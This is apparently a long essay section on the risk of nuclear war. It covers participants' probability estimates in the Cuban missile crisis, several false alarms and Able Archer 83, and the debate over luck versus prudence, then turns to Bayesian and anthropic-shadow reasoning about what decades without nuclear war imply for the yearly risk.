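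The Cuban missile crisis ended with a bargain. The United States publicly promised not to invade Cuba, and Kennedy privately promised, through his brother Robert, to remove the American missiles from Turkey. Only about half of his top advisers knew about the private promise, which stayed secret for about 25 years. During that time, people who studied the crisis as a lesson in firmness did not know about the main concession.

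### How likely did the participants think war was?

The men who managed the crisis disagreed widely about how dangerous it had been. The estimates below come from Hellman's Stanford handout and from Nye, who met several of Kennedy's surviving advisers at Harvard in 1987.

| Participant | Post in 1962 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy | President | Between one in three and even, for war |
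| McGeorge Bundy | National security adviser | About one in 100, for war |
| Robert McNamara | Secretary of defense | One in 50 at the time, for nuclear war; much higher after he learned about the warheads in Cuba |
| Douglas Dillon | Treasury secretary | About zero, for nuclear war |
| Maxwell Taylor | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Low, for nuclear war |

The estimates differ partly because Kennedy was talking about war, which might have stayed conventional, while Dillon was talking about a nuclear exchange. Dillon recalled that military action had come to look increasingly necessary, yet he saw no real risk of its turning nuclear. He could hold both views only because he did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons they could use against an invasion. Nye reports that Dillon was willing to push the Soviets harder than McNamara was, so Dillon's low estimate also affected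 his advice.

Memory also makes these estimates less reliable. McNamara told the Harvard meeting that he had thought the chance was one in 50, but in a book published the previous year, he described leaving the White House that week afraid that he might never see another Saturday night. People don't usually feel that way about a 2 percent risk. Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst who worked for the Pentagon during the crisis, puts the danger on 27 October above the one in ten he attributes to the official Paul Nitze. His estimate, in *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, relies on facts that emerged thirty or forty years later, such as the nuclear torpedo.

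Hellman discounts Bundy's and Dillon's estimates because they did not know about the torpedo or the tactical weapons, and he uses a range of 10 to 50 percent for the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of nuclear weapons. What they did not know is a good reason to raise their estimates, but not to discard them. Kennedy did not know about these weapons either. The optimists may also have been right that Khrushchev would back down before nuclear war. Radchenko finds no evidence that Khrushchev seriously considered a nuclear strike from Cuba, and Khrushchev was horrified when Castro hinted at one.

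These differences greatly affect estimates of long-term risk. If a crisis like this one came every thirty years and nothing else carried any risk, the chance of war within 85 years would be 3 percent using Bundy's figure and 76 percent using the upper end of Kennedy's range.

### Four false alarms

Kennedy had a week to change his mind, but officers who receive a warning of a missile attack have only minutes to decide whether to believe it.

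On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a massive Soviet strike, as did screens at other command posts. A training tape was feeding a simulated attack into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and judged the warning false within minutes.

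The second American case occurred on 3 June 1980, when a faulty chip in a communications device inserted the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming missiles, then 220, and the numbers kept changing without any pattern. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors had again detected nothing, and the duty officers called off the alert. The fault recurred three days later.

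Neither alarm required a decision from President Jimmy Carter, but one may have come close. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later said that a call woke him in the night with a report of 220 missiles, and that a second call put the number at 2,200. He was about to wake Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. Historians are not certain which incident he was remembering.

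In both American cases, an independent source of information contradicted the display within minutes. Stanislav Petrov had no such source on the night of 25 to 26 September 1983, when he was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre near Moscow for the Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more, and ground radars could not confirm or refute the report until any missiles came over the horizon. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. He told his superiors that it was a malfunction, but later admitted that he had not been sure. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames.

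Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had reported an attack, his report would have gone up the chain of command to the general staff and then to Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader. When Petrov received an award at the United Nations in 2006, the Russian mission insisted that neither country would have decided to use nuclear weapons on data from a single system, and that radars and other sources would have had to confirm an attack. If Soviet officers followed that rule in 1983, a wrong report would have led to an alert and some terrible minutes of waiting before the radars showed no missiles.

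However, the Russian government had an obvious interest in saying so. The alarm also came at a tense time. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, Andropov was seriously ill, and his intelligence services were looking for signs of a surprise attack. Nobody knows whether leaders in that state of mind would have waited for radar confirmation, and Petrov's decision meant that they never faced that choice. The claim that he prevented a nuclear war is true only if every later safeguard would have failed.

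The Norwegian case of 25 January 1995 was different because the radar was working properly. It detected a Black Brant rocket that scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews, who thought the rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which links the president to the military command, for the first time. Within minutes it was clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it fell into the sea. Analysts still disagree about how seriously Yeltsin and his generals took the alarm. Relations with the United States were far better than in 1983, and a lone rocket made little sense as an attack unless it was meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack.

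### Able Archer 83

Six weeks after the Petrov false alarm, NATO officers rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. NATO held the exercise every year, but this one included new release procedures, a simulated move to the highest state of alert and dummy warheads that looked real. Unlike in earlier years, the Soviet Union put some air units in East Germany and Poland on alert, and Soviet intelligence sent its foreign stations an urgent but mistaken report that American forces had also gone on alert.

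Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, had to make sense of this unusual activity. He told his commander, General Billy Minter, that it was probably a response to the exercise. Minter asked whether they should raise the real alert level of their own forces. Perroots advised him to wait and watch, because there was not enough evidence to justify raising it. The exercise ended a few days later, and the Soviet units stood down. Perroots described the episode in a 1989 memorandum, which the State Department published in 2021.

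In *Apocalypse Averted*, Kaplan (2021) takes the memorandum as proof that the world came much closer to nuclear war than historians had realised. The newly released documents describe a Soviet air commander ordering his units to make "preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons", and Kaplan says that crews loaded nuclear bombs onto several aircraft. On his account, top Soviet leaders believed that NATO was about to strike first, and a matching American alert might have started the war that both sides feared. Only Perroots recognised that the Soviets were reacting to the exercise.

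Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, rejects nearly all of this. He says the disputed passage in the memorandum describes an analytical team's opinion that some aircraft had gone on alert carrying electronic jamming equipment, which does not prove that they were carrying live nuclear weapons. In a 1984 estimate, American intelligence analysts drew the opposite conclusion from Kaplan's, reasoning that Moscow would have alerted far more than a few air units if it had really expected an attack. Miles also points out that Perroots saw nothing unusual in Soviet interest before the exercise. Perroots changed his mind later, when he learned what Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer secretly working for Britain, had reported about Moscow's fears.

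Miles's better evidence comes from the Warsaw Pact. East Germany's defence minister briefed his country's leader on Able Archer without any alarm, and the East German military knew the exercise's script in advance. A Czechoslovak intelligence report covers the exercise in barely more than a page. Several Soviet generals later denied that anybody had expected an attack. One of them explained that Soviet officers were listening to NATO's channels for releasing nuclear weapons and believed they would recognise a real order.

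Kaplan and Miles both cite Robert McFarlane, Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, in support of their opposing accounts. Kaplan cites McFarlane's recollection that Reagan read Gordievsky's reports with "genuine anxiety". Miles cites McFarlane telling intelligence officials in 1988 that Reagan saw the reports as part of a wider Soviet campaign, and that the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending to be afraid. A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about an attack that the United States ought to reassure them. The entry supports Kaplan on Reagan's reaction, but it is little evidence of what the Soviets had believed.

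Miles's case that the Kremlin was not about to launch a war is much stronger than the opposing case. No document from the Soviet leadership shows that it was, and if it had been, one would expect at least a few former officials to remember believing that nuclear war was imminent. But many Soviet records remain closed, some discussions may have taken place at Andropov's hospital bedside, and retired generals may not like to admit they were frightened. Miles's evidence is also weaker on what could have happened lower in the chain of command. If a commander in Poland or East Germany did order his units to prepare nuclear weapons for immediate use, an accident or a hostile American move could have been dangerous whatever the leaders in Moscow believed, though nobody has yet shown how dangerous.

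### Ukraine, South Asia and Iran

In the autumn of 2022, as Russia lost ground in Ukraine, American officials saw what they took to be possible preparations for using a nuclear weapon there. According to Bunn, US agencies put the chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons at 50 percent if the Ukrainian counteroffensive threatened Crimea. This matches the top of Kennedy's range, but it was conditional. Ukraine retook the city of Kherson that November but did not go on to threaten Crimea on the ground, so the condition was not met. The estimate was also for the use of nuclear weapons in Ukraine, which would not necessarily have led to a nuclear war between Russia and the United States.

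The American government contacted the Kremlin directly, offering reassurances and making threats that it has not made public. Radchenko cites this as an example of how safeguards have improved since 1962. The United States could see what Russia was doing, and the two sides could talk to each other. He says it is still uncertain whether Putin intended to use a weapon or only wanted the Americans to think so. If he was bluffing, the safeguards worked against a much smaller danger. Some of them have since weakened. Bunn reported in September 2026 that almost all dialogue between the two governments had ended and the last treaty limiting their nuclear forces had expired in February.

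India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir and India blamed Pakistan. Bunn describes it as the first large-scale aerial combat, with missile and drone strikes, between nuclear-armed states. The strikes reached deeper than any in fifty years. On the last day Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, and the defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned. This may have been a nuclear signal, a muddle or both. A ceasefire followed within hours. The two governments have stopped each of their recent crises without using nuclear weapons, but what their leaders considered in May 2025 is still mostly secret. After the Cuban crisis, it took the Americans thirty years to learn about the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons on the island.

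The war with Iran, which was still going on when Bunn spoke in September 2026, is a different case because Iran has no nuclear weapons. A war in 2025 had greatly reduced its nuclear capabilities, but Bunn does not think the later war did. Iran still has enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs, and foreign inspectors are seeing little of its programme. Bunn guesses that the attacks have made Iran more likely to have nuclear weapons in ten years, because its leaders now have a stronger reason to want a deterrent.

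## Was nuclear war avoided by luck or by good judgement?

Historians can agree on what happened in these crises and false alarms and still disagree about why none of them ended in nuclear war. Some credit luck, and others credit careful people and sound procedures. The dispute matters to the fourth premise of the pessimistic argument because if good judgement prevented war, it may continue to do so, but past luck is no reason to expect more luck.

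### The case for luck

Lewis and colleagues studied their thirteen cases for the London institute Chatham House. They concluded that the chance of inadvertent nuclear use had been higher than most people believed, and that the world had been lucky. Their argument is that in several of the incidents an individual averted disaster, often by ignoring protocol. The people who wrote the protocol cannot take credit when someone averted disaster by ignoring it. Petrov, for example, was supposed to pass on the warning of attack, but he reported it as a malfunction.

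The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the report, has since tried to make luck a concept scholars can use. Nuclear luck is the part of a good outcome that the controls and decisions of those in charge do not explain. For example, no decision by Kennedy or Khrushchev explains why the American and Soviet fighters over Siberia in 1962 never met. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, Pelopidas (2020) complains that political and military leaders have long acknowledged such luck while scholars have left it out. He thinks a bias towards survival has shaped the scholarship. Everybody who studies these crises knows they ended safely, which makes a safe ending look more likely than it may have been.

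Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, traces overconfidence about controlling nuclear crises to three failures to learn from them. He particularly disputes the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically produce fear, which in turn deters. His main example is France, where he finds that some of the sources of overconfidence are acute. He uses unpublished French documents to follow how interpretations of the Cuban crisis changed there. He blames many misconceptions on writers who extrapolate from theory.

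Some historians of the Cuban crisis agree with him. In *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, Plokhy calls the traditional story of Kennedy's wisdom and secret diplomacy only half true. He uses Soviet sources, including recently opened KGB files, to argue that "sheer luck" did more than anything else to prevent nuclear war. But Voorhees denied that luck saved B-59, so the Soviet testimony alone does not settle the question.

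### The case for prudence

The French defence analyst Bruno Tertrais reached the opposite conclusion from a much larger sample. In *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), he reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents since 1945. He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons acted responsibly and carefully. He judged that even the worst incidents were not very close to nuclear use and that others were nowhere near it. The size of the sample helps his case, because the most frightening moments alone cannot show how leaders usually behave.

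Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, offered the best-known explanation for this caution. *How Dangerous?* (Gavin, 2020) summarises the reasoning he shared with like-minded theorists, which is that very few political goals are worth a nuclear war, so states press their claims only so far and back down well before one starts. Most of these theorists thought the spread of nuclear weapons was tolerable, but Waltz came close to welcoming it. His theory does not require wise leaders, because even a mediocre one can see that a nuclear exchange would be ruinous, whereas a government in 1914 could mistakenly hope to win a war with bearable losses.

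John Mueller, another political scientist, doubts that nuclear weapons prevented a war between the great powers. In a 1988 article on their "essential irrelevance", which Lewis and colleagues cite, he argued that the memory of the Second World War and broad satisfaction with the post-war order had already made those powers unwilling to fight each other. He has since argued that people greatly exaggerate the nuclear danger. Waltz and Mueller both expect leaders to be cautious, but Waltz thinks this depends on leaders continuing to fear the weapons, while Mueller thinks it depends on them continuing to believe that a major war is not worth fighting.

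Both theories explain deliberate decisions better than accidents. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott (2023) list accidents and self-control as separate sources of risk when states threaten each other with nuclear war. Fear of retaliation restrains a president who is considering an attack, but it doesn't stop a faulty chip from causing a false warning, and it could make the president act on that warning faster.

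The behaviour of nuclear-armed states is also evidence against the theory. According to *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of four books published since 2020, Mark Bell, Francis Gavin, Brendan Green, and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press all start from the puzzle of why nuclear-armed states have gone on competing if their weapons make them as secure as Waltz believed. The United States has been the most conspicuous example. Kennedy's conduct also counts against the theory. Stigler warns against exaggerating threats in *The Danger of False Peril* (2016), but he still finds it sobering that a president would start a confrontation that he thought had up to an even chance of leading to war.

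Waltz's theory also implies that new nuclear states will be about as cautious as the old ones. But *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* points out that many of their leaders run personalist regimes, in which institutions and public opinion constrain them less. Tertrais's favourable verdict may therefore apply only to past leaders. His total also combines very different events. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that scholars tend to treat such crises as a single group with a shared logic, yet disagree about what that logic is.

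Gavin belongs only partly on this side of the debate. He thinks American fears of nuclear terrorism and new nuclear states are out of proportion. Using one or two crude bombs would be horrific but could not compare with the full-scale war the superpowers once risked. He suggests there has arguably been no real threat of such a war since 1962. He wrote this before the autumn of 2022, when American agencies thought Russia might well use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine.

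But Gavin does not claim to know why the superpowers never fought. He points out that historians have read millions of pages on the origins of the First World War and still disagree, and that explaining a war that never happened is harder. His archival work makes him doubt the prominent scholars who have told him that deterrence theory already contains everything we need to know. For example, strategists said the Kennedy administration had replaced the plan for one massive nuclear strike with a range of flexible options, but when Schlesinger examined the war plans years later as Nixon's defense secretary, he was stunned to find the massive strike still there.

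### What makes an event a near miss

Calling an event a near miss means claiming that things would have gone differently if a specific fact had changed, such as which officer was on duty. Supporting that claim requires an account of what would have followed. It also requires counting the barriers that still stood between the event and a nuclear explosion, with some idea of how reliable each one was. Lewis and colleagues are strong on what could have changed and what would have followed, but weaker on the remaining barriers. They acknowledge that somebody above Petrov might have reached the same conclusion he did, but they do not estimate how likely that was.

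Such claims are usually impossible to test, but one of the thirteen cases comes close to an experiment. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet intelligence colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, had a code to warn of an imminent Soviet attack. He was to telephone twice, one minute apart, and blow three short breaths into the receiver each time. The calls came in November 1962, after his arrest. Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow, guessed correctly that the Soviets had caught Penkovsky and learned the code. Cowell should have told London and Washington about the warning, but he kept it to himself.

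Lewis and colleagues count this as a case of good individual judgement preventing a crisis. But Penkovsky's American handler also received the calls, and he reported them. His superiors made further checks, and the worst that followed was the capture and expulsion of an American diplomat. Cowell's disobedience was sensible, but the outcome on the American side suggests that it was not necessary. One case cannot show that the later safeguards would always have worked, but it does show that an account of one person's good judgement is incomplete unless it also considers what his superiors would have done.

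Counting barriers can also make people too confident. Suppose three barriers remain after a false alarm and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a thousand. But the same conditions can weaken all of them at once. Suppose each barrier fails one time in two during the tensest 1 percent of the time. All three then fail one time in eight during those periods. The overall chance that all three fail rises to about one in 450, and more than half of that risk comes from the tensest 1 percent of the time.

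Barriers of the same kind do fail together. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly fitted six nuclear-armed cruise missiles to a bomber, whose crew flew them to Louisiana without knowing what they were carrying. The rules required three groups to verify what was in the missiles, but none did so properly, and the air force lost track of the warheads for 36 hours. The incident did not come close to a launch, but it is a reason to be cautious about multiplying the small failure probabilities of separate safeguards together, which assumes that they fail independently.

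Timing may therefore matter as much as the number of barriers. When the training tape set off the alarm in November 1979, relations with Moscow were calm enough for officers to be sceptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Relations were much worse when Petrov's alarm went off.

### One alarm, two readings

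On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip caused American warning screens to show missiles that did not exist. This false alarm is unusually well documented because the Senate Armed Services Committee had two of its members investigate it. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), gives enough detail to argue either that the system failed or that it held.

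The argument that it failed begins with the design. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to check that its lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, so one bad chip could turn a routine test into a report of an attack. NORAD's staff could not see what their own equipment was sending, so when Strategic Air Command telephoned to ask about the missiles, they did not know what the call was about.

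The response went further than it should have. The president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off, and its counterpart in the Pacific took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later, technicians ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and bomber crews responded to the false warnings by starting their engines a second time. In an earlier incident, on 28 May, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes this incident as unknown to the public until officials declassified a memo about it.

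The argument that the American warning system worked starts with its design, which combined satellites that detect the heat of a rocket motor with radars that track the missile itself. Strategic Air Command received data on submarine-launched missiles both directly from the sensors and through NORAD, so its officers could compare the two. The direct feed showed no missiles, and different command posts saw different numbers in the data from NORAD, so they all concluded within minutes that the warning was false.

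Several steps remained before anybody could have ordered a launch. Officers assessed a possible attack in up to three conferences. The first involved the duty officers at the command posts, the second brought in senior commanders, and the third included the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 conferences of the first kind about possible threats to North America. From the start of 1979 until the senators' report, they held four of the second kind. Nobody had ever convened the third. On 3 June the duty officer at the Pentagon called the second kind to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no attack.

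Hart and Goldwater favoured the second argument. They denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war, and wrote that in a real sense "the total system worked properly", because people had corrected the mechanical error. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, went further in a memo to Carter that Time magazine later reported. He wrote that the automated equipment would produce misleading warnings again, but that there was "no chance" anyone would take irretrievable action because of them.

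Both arguments can be correct, since one concerns the equipment and the other concerns the equipment and its operators together. The second matters more for the long-term risk. The officers made good use of a screen that contradicted the false one, in a month without a crisis. That is good evidence about similar alarms, but much weaker evidence about an alarm that several sensors seem to confirm while the two countries are close to war, so Brown's "no chance" is too strong.

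The senators also noticed an "air of confusion" after the officers had decided the data were false. They asked whether the same people could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. In a memo from the time, published by the National Security Archive, an official praised the human safeguards but was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one. Officers who distrust warnings protect the world from false alarms, but they also make launch on warning less reliable. NORAD could reduce this conflict only by making false warnings rarer. It changed the format of its test messages and added error checks. In its 1981 report to Congress, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, GAO said it expected these changes to prevent a repeat of the June alarms.

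### Were Petrov and Arkhipov lucky accidents?

Armed forces don't choose the officers who handle nuclear weapons at random. If the Soviet military deliberately put thoughtful people in these posts, then Petrov's decision was partly the result of its policy. How much was luck depends on what the other officers who could have been on duty would have done. Having Petrov there mattered little if nine out of ten of them would have made the same decision, but a great deal if only half would have.

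Lewis and colleagues give some evidence that luck played a part. Petrov was covering another supervisor's shift that night, and they say his scientific background let him analyse the data in a way that regular operators could not have. They conclude that "prudent judgment", rather than trained judgement, prevented nuclear use in their cases. By this they mean a practical wisdom that recognises what is unknown and may require disobedience.

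This distinction seems too sharp. Soviet doctrine had taught Petrov to expect a massive first strike, so five missiles looked wrong to him, and he understood the satellites well enough to distrust them. His training gave him most of the reasons to disobey his instructions, though it could not give him the courage. The former Soviet general Valery Yarynich, whom Lewis and colleagues cite, said false alarms were frequent. If so, other officers must have dismissed some of them, and Petrov was less unusual than his fame suggests.

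Arkhipov's case is different because, if the best-known version is true, he broke no rule. Lewis and colleagues report that three senior officers on B-59 had to agree before it could fire its nuclear torpedo, and the procedure allowed any of them to refuse. Arkhipov's rank wasn't luck either, since the navy had made him chief of staff of the whole brigade. But it was lucky that he sailed on B-59, because on the other three submarines only the captain and the political officer had to agree.

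Selection and training can also lead officers to act dangerously. During the same operation, Nikolai Shumkov, the captain of B-130, ordered his crew to ready torpedoes, apparently without meaning to fire them. He was mainly worried that the political officer would report him for seeming reluctant. The political officer's consent was meant to be a safeguard, but his presence gave Shumkov a reason to appear more willing to fire than he was.

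So Petrov and Arkhipov are poor examples of pure luck, because they used good judgement that their institutions had helped to form. But those institutions had not ensured that somebody like them would be present, so their presence still counts as luck under the definition of nuclear luck.

### What is missing from the record

Lewis and colleagues say that their thirteen cases may be a complete list or only a small part of the total. Nine involve the Soviet Union, Russia or the United States. India and Pakistan account for two, and Britain and Israel for one each. There are no cases from China, France or North Korea. All the false alarms from warning systems were American, Soviet or Russian.

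Part of this pattern is probably real. A country that keeps its warheads apart from its missiles cannot launch on a false warning. India did this when Lewis and colleagues wrote in 2014, and China and North Korea were thought to do the same. But secrecy also explains part of the pattern, because the governments that release the most documents look the most dangerous. Lewis and colleagues urge readers not to punish Britain and the United States for being relatively open. Even the American record has large gaps. Rowan notes in *A Perfect Record* that no nuclear warhead has detonated by accident or gone off in an unauthorised launch, but she adds that the government publishes little about how it assesses the risk, and that its assessments may not take enough account of human error.

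The Israeli case shows how thin the evidence can be. During the 1973 war with Egypt and Syria, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, reportedly asked the prime minister, Golda Meir, to authorise preparations for a nuclear demonstration. He raised it at the end of a meeting as people were leaving, and she refused. Rumours of this circulated for decades, but only two Israelis confirmed it, both late in life. Meir may have shown good judgement, or Dayan's request may have been less serious than it sounds.

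It is unclear who was in control of China's armed forces during a confrontation with the Soviet Union in 1969. Lin Biao, Mao Zedong's designated successor, put them on alert in an order that included instructions for the country's small nuclear force. After Lin died in 1971, the government said he had acted without proper authority, but many analysts think he would not have dared to give the order without Mao's approval.

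Witnesses have reasons to make events sound calmer or more alarming than they were. Officials want to seem in control, and a government that depends on deterrence has to reassure its allies as well as frighten its enemies. People who were present may remember more drama than there was. Senator Charles Percy, who was at NORAD during the 1979 alarm, later said that "panic broke out", in what felt like hours but must have been about six minutes. His account is hard to reconcile with officers calmly checking their radars, though both may have happened in different parts of the building.

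Writers then choose the most exciting cases. The 147 conferences about possible threats make dull reading, and few people have heard of them. Lewis and colleagues left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 because deliberate manoeuvring, rather than misperception, had driven it. This was reasonable for a study of how human judgement prevents nuclear use, but a list chosen that way cannot show how often safety depended on one person's judgement. Tertrais's larger sample avoids some of this bias, but it includes only events that somebody has revealed.

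### What could the archives settle?

More documents would resolve several of these disputes. British bomber crews all remember sitting in their aircraft at five minutes' readiness on the afternoon of 27 October 1962, but official sources describe a lower state of alert. Squadron records might show which account is right and who gave the order. A fully signed copy of the draft order of 8 September would strengthen the case that Pliyev was at first allowed to use battlefield nuclear weapons on his own authority.

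The most valuable records would be the logs from Serpukhov-15 and the Soviet general staff's procedures for 1983. Historians could learn from the logs how many false alarms there were and how officers on other shifts responded, and therefore how exceptional Petrov was. The procedures could confirm or refute Russia's later claim that its leaders would have waited for radar confirmation. The equivalent files from China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea might matter even more, since almost any well-documented false alarm from those countries would be new evidence.

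Documents are less help with decisions leaders never had to make. No archive can show how Kennedy would have responded if B-59 had destroyed an American warship. Historians can only reason from his standing plans and his conduct in lesser emergencies, such as the loss of the U-2 over Cuba.

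## What does the absence of nuclear war since 1945 show about the yearly risk?

No crisis or false alarm since 1945 has ended in nuclear war. Whatever the reason, an analyst can try to estimate the yearly risk from that fact alone by asking how unlikely so many years without nuclear war would be at different levels of risk.

Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, which gives 71 years up to 2026. If the risk is the same every year, the formula for repeated exposure gives these chances of getting through all 71:

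| Yearly risk | Chance of 71 years without a nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 93 percent |
| One third of 1 percent | 79 percent |
| 1 percent | 49 percent |
| 3 percent | 12 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.06 percent |

Survival is therefore strong evidence against a very high risk. It favours a yearly risk of 0.1 percent over one of 10 percent by about 1,650 to one, but over one of 1 percent by only 1.9 to one. The second ratio is about as strong as the evidence from a single coin toss, where heads favours a two-headed coin over a fair one by two to one. Counting from 1945 instead adds ten years and raises that ratio to only 2.1 to one. It would reach twenty to one only if the world avoided nuclear war until the 2280s.

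Counting crises instead of years does not help much in estimating the risk. Surviving one crisis as grave as the Cuban missile crisis is only 1.8 times as likely with a 10% chance of war per crisis as with a 50% chance.

### The prior

To turn these ratios into probabilities, a person also needs a prior, which is the probability they gave each level of risk before seeing the evidence. Bayes' rule is to multiply the prior odds by the ratio. Suppose a pessimist and an optimist agree that the yearly risk is either 0.1 percent or 1 percent. The pessimist puts the chance that it is 1 percent at 90 percent, and the optimist puts it at 10 percent. After 71 years without a nuclear war, the pessimist should lower that chance to 83 percent and the optimist to just under 6 percent, which narrows the gap between them from 80 percentage points to 77.

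More than one prior can seem neutral to somebody with no opinion about the yearly risk. Treating every yearly risk from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely gives an average estimate of 1.4 percent after 71 years without nuclear war. Treating each power of ten as equally likely, from one in a hundred million up to certainty, gives 0.1 percent. Neither prior is impartial, because the first implies an even chance of nuclear war in the first year, which nobody believes, and the second assumes much of what the optimists need to show by starting with an even chance that the yearly risk is below one in 10,000.

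The same difficulty comes up in forecasts of particular conflicts. In an online exchange about the war in Ukraine, two reviewers signing as Peter and Josh pointed out that a forecaster can "stack the deck" through the choice of categories. A forecaster might divide the possible outcomes of nuclear use into a one-off accident, containment on one battlefield, containment in one region, containment in Ukraine and so on, and start by treating them all as equally likely. A large nuclear war would then get a low probability because most of the categories are kinds of containment.

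It is also unclear which events to count. Counting the nuclear war of 1945 gives a naive yearly rate of one in 72 for the period up to 2018. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett reject that figure in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018). Only one country had the bomb in 1945, so it could attack without fear of nuclear retaliation. The risk also changes with each year's politics, and several incidents since 1945 might have ended in war. Finally, a large enough nuclear war would leave nobody to look back on it, so anyone studying the record will see a history without one. They think this makes the true risk higher than the record suggests.

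### The anthropic shadow

That objection comes from a 2010 paper by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for past catastrophes that would have left nobody alive to observe them. They claim that survivors who estimate a risk from their own history will tend to underestimate it. For events that would certainly wipe out humanity, they write, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

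Their main example is a supervolcano. Suppose an eruption occurs in half of all periods and humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. Any period then has a 50 percent chance of no eruption and a 5 percent chance of an eruption that people survive. Survivors looking back will therefore find eruptions in only 5 periods out of every 55, or one in eleven. The true rate is 5.5 times the rate they see.

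Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that the survivors should multiply their estimate by 5.5. He points out that they know both the number of eruptions and that humanity is still alive, and that long survival is itself evidence of a low rate. Given that humanity has survived, a short list of eruptions suggests a higher true rate than the list implies. The two effects roughly cancel, so survivors who account for both end up with an estimate close to the rate they observed.

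For example, suppose the survivors find two eruptions in 22 periods and want to know whether the true rate is one in two or one in eleven. Given that they survived, finding so few eruptions favours one in two by about 15 to one, because survivors at the higher rate would typically see about that many. But humanity is far less likely to last 22 periods at the higher rate, so its survival favours one in eleven by about 79,000 to one. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour one in eleven by about 5,150 to one, which is exactly the ratio for a coin that lands heads twice in 22 tosses.

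Thomas uses the coin example to argue that nothing special is going on. Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. His dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but this time it stays silent. The silence would suggest there were few heads, but Jacob has already counted them, so it gives him no further information about the coin. In the volcano case, a fatal eruption corresponds to a bark.

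One difference remains, because Jacob would still be there if the dog had barked. So Thomas imagines Jill, who lives safely on Mars and studies the earth's history, and Jack, who lives on earth. Only Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption in the earth's past. But they both know the same facts about the eruptions. Thomas argues that they should reach the same estimate, because what a person ought to believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not easily have had other evidence.

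The opposite view is tempting because humanity's situation resembles cases of survivorship bias, the error of treating survivors as typical. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are no evidence that the diet is healthy, because the researcher could have found them even if it were not. If the researcher had picked the same ten people at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, that would be very good evidence. Thomas thinks one has to work through the probabilities to see which case humanity's survival resembles.

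He expects resistance to one of his premises, that how strongly people expect an event should match its known chance, even when the event affects how many people will ever live. Someone who starts by imagining that they don't know which person in the world they are might disagree. This disagreement matters less than it seems, because in a simple model of the Cold War where every history without extinction contains the same number of people, survival is evidence of lower risk under both of the best-known rules for reasoning from one's own existence.

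If Thomas is right, long survival can be very powerful evidence. He discusses a study of natural extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), which uses our species' roughly 200,000 years of existence. Survival for that long favours a yearly extinction rate of one in a hundred million over a rate of seven in 100,000 by about a million to one. On his account, the nuclear record is weak evidence because 71 years is a short time, not because of the anthropic shadow.

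Even if he is wrong, the shadow would hardly matter here, because most nuclear wars would leave people alive to record them. People would certainly remember a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, for example, and there has not been one. Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war is 1 percent and one such war in ten kills everybody. Survivors would see nuclear wars at a rate of 0.9 percent a year, so the correction that Ćirković and his co-authors call for would raise their estimate by about a ninth. If half of all nuclear wars killed everybody, the correction would only double the estimate.

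### Accident chains

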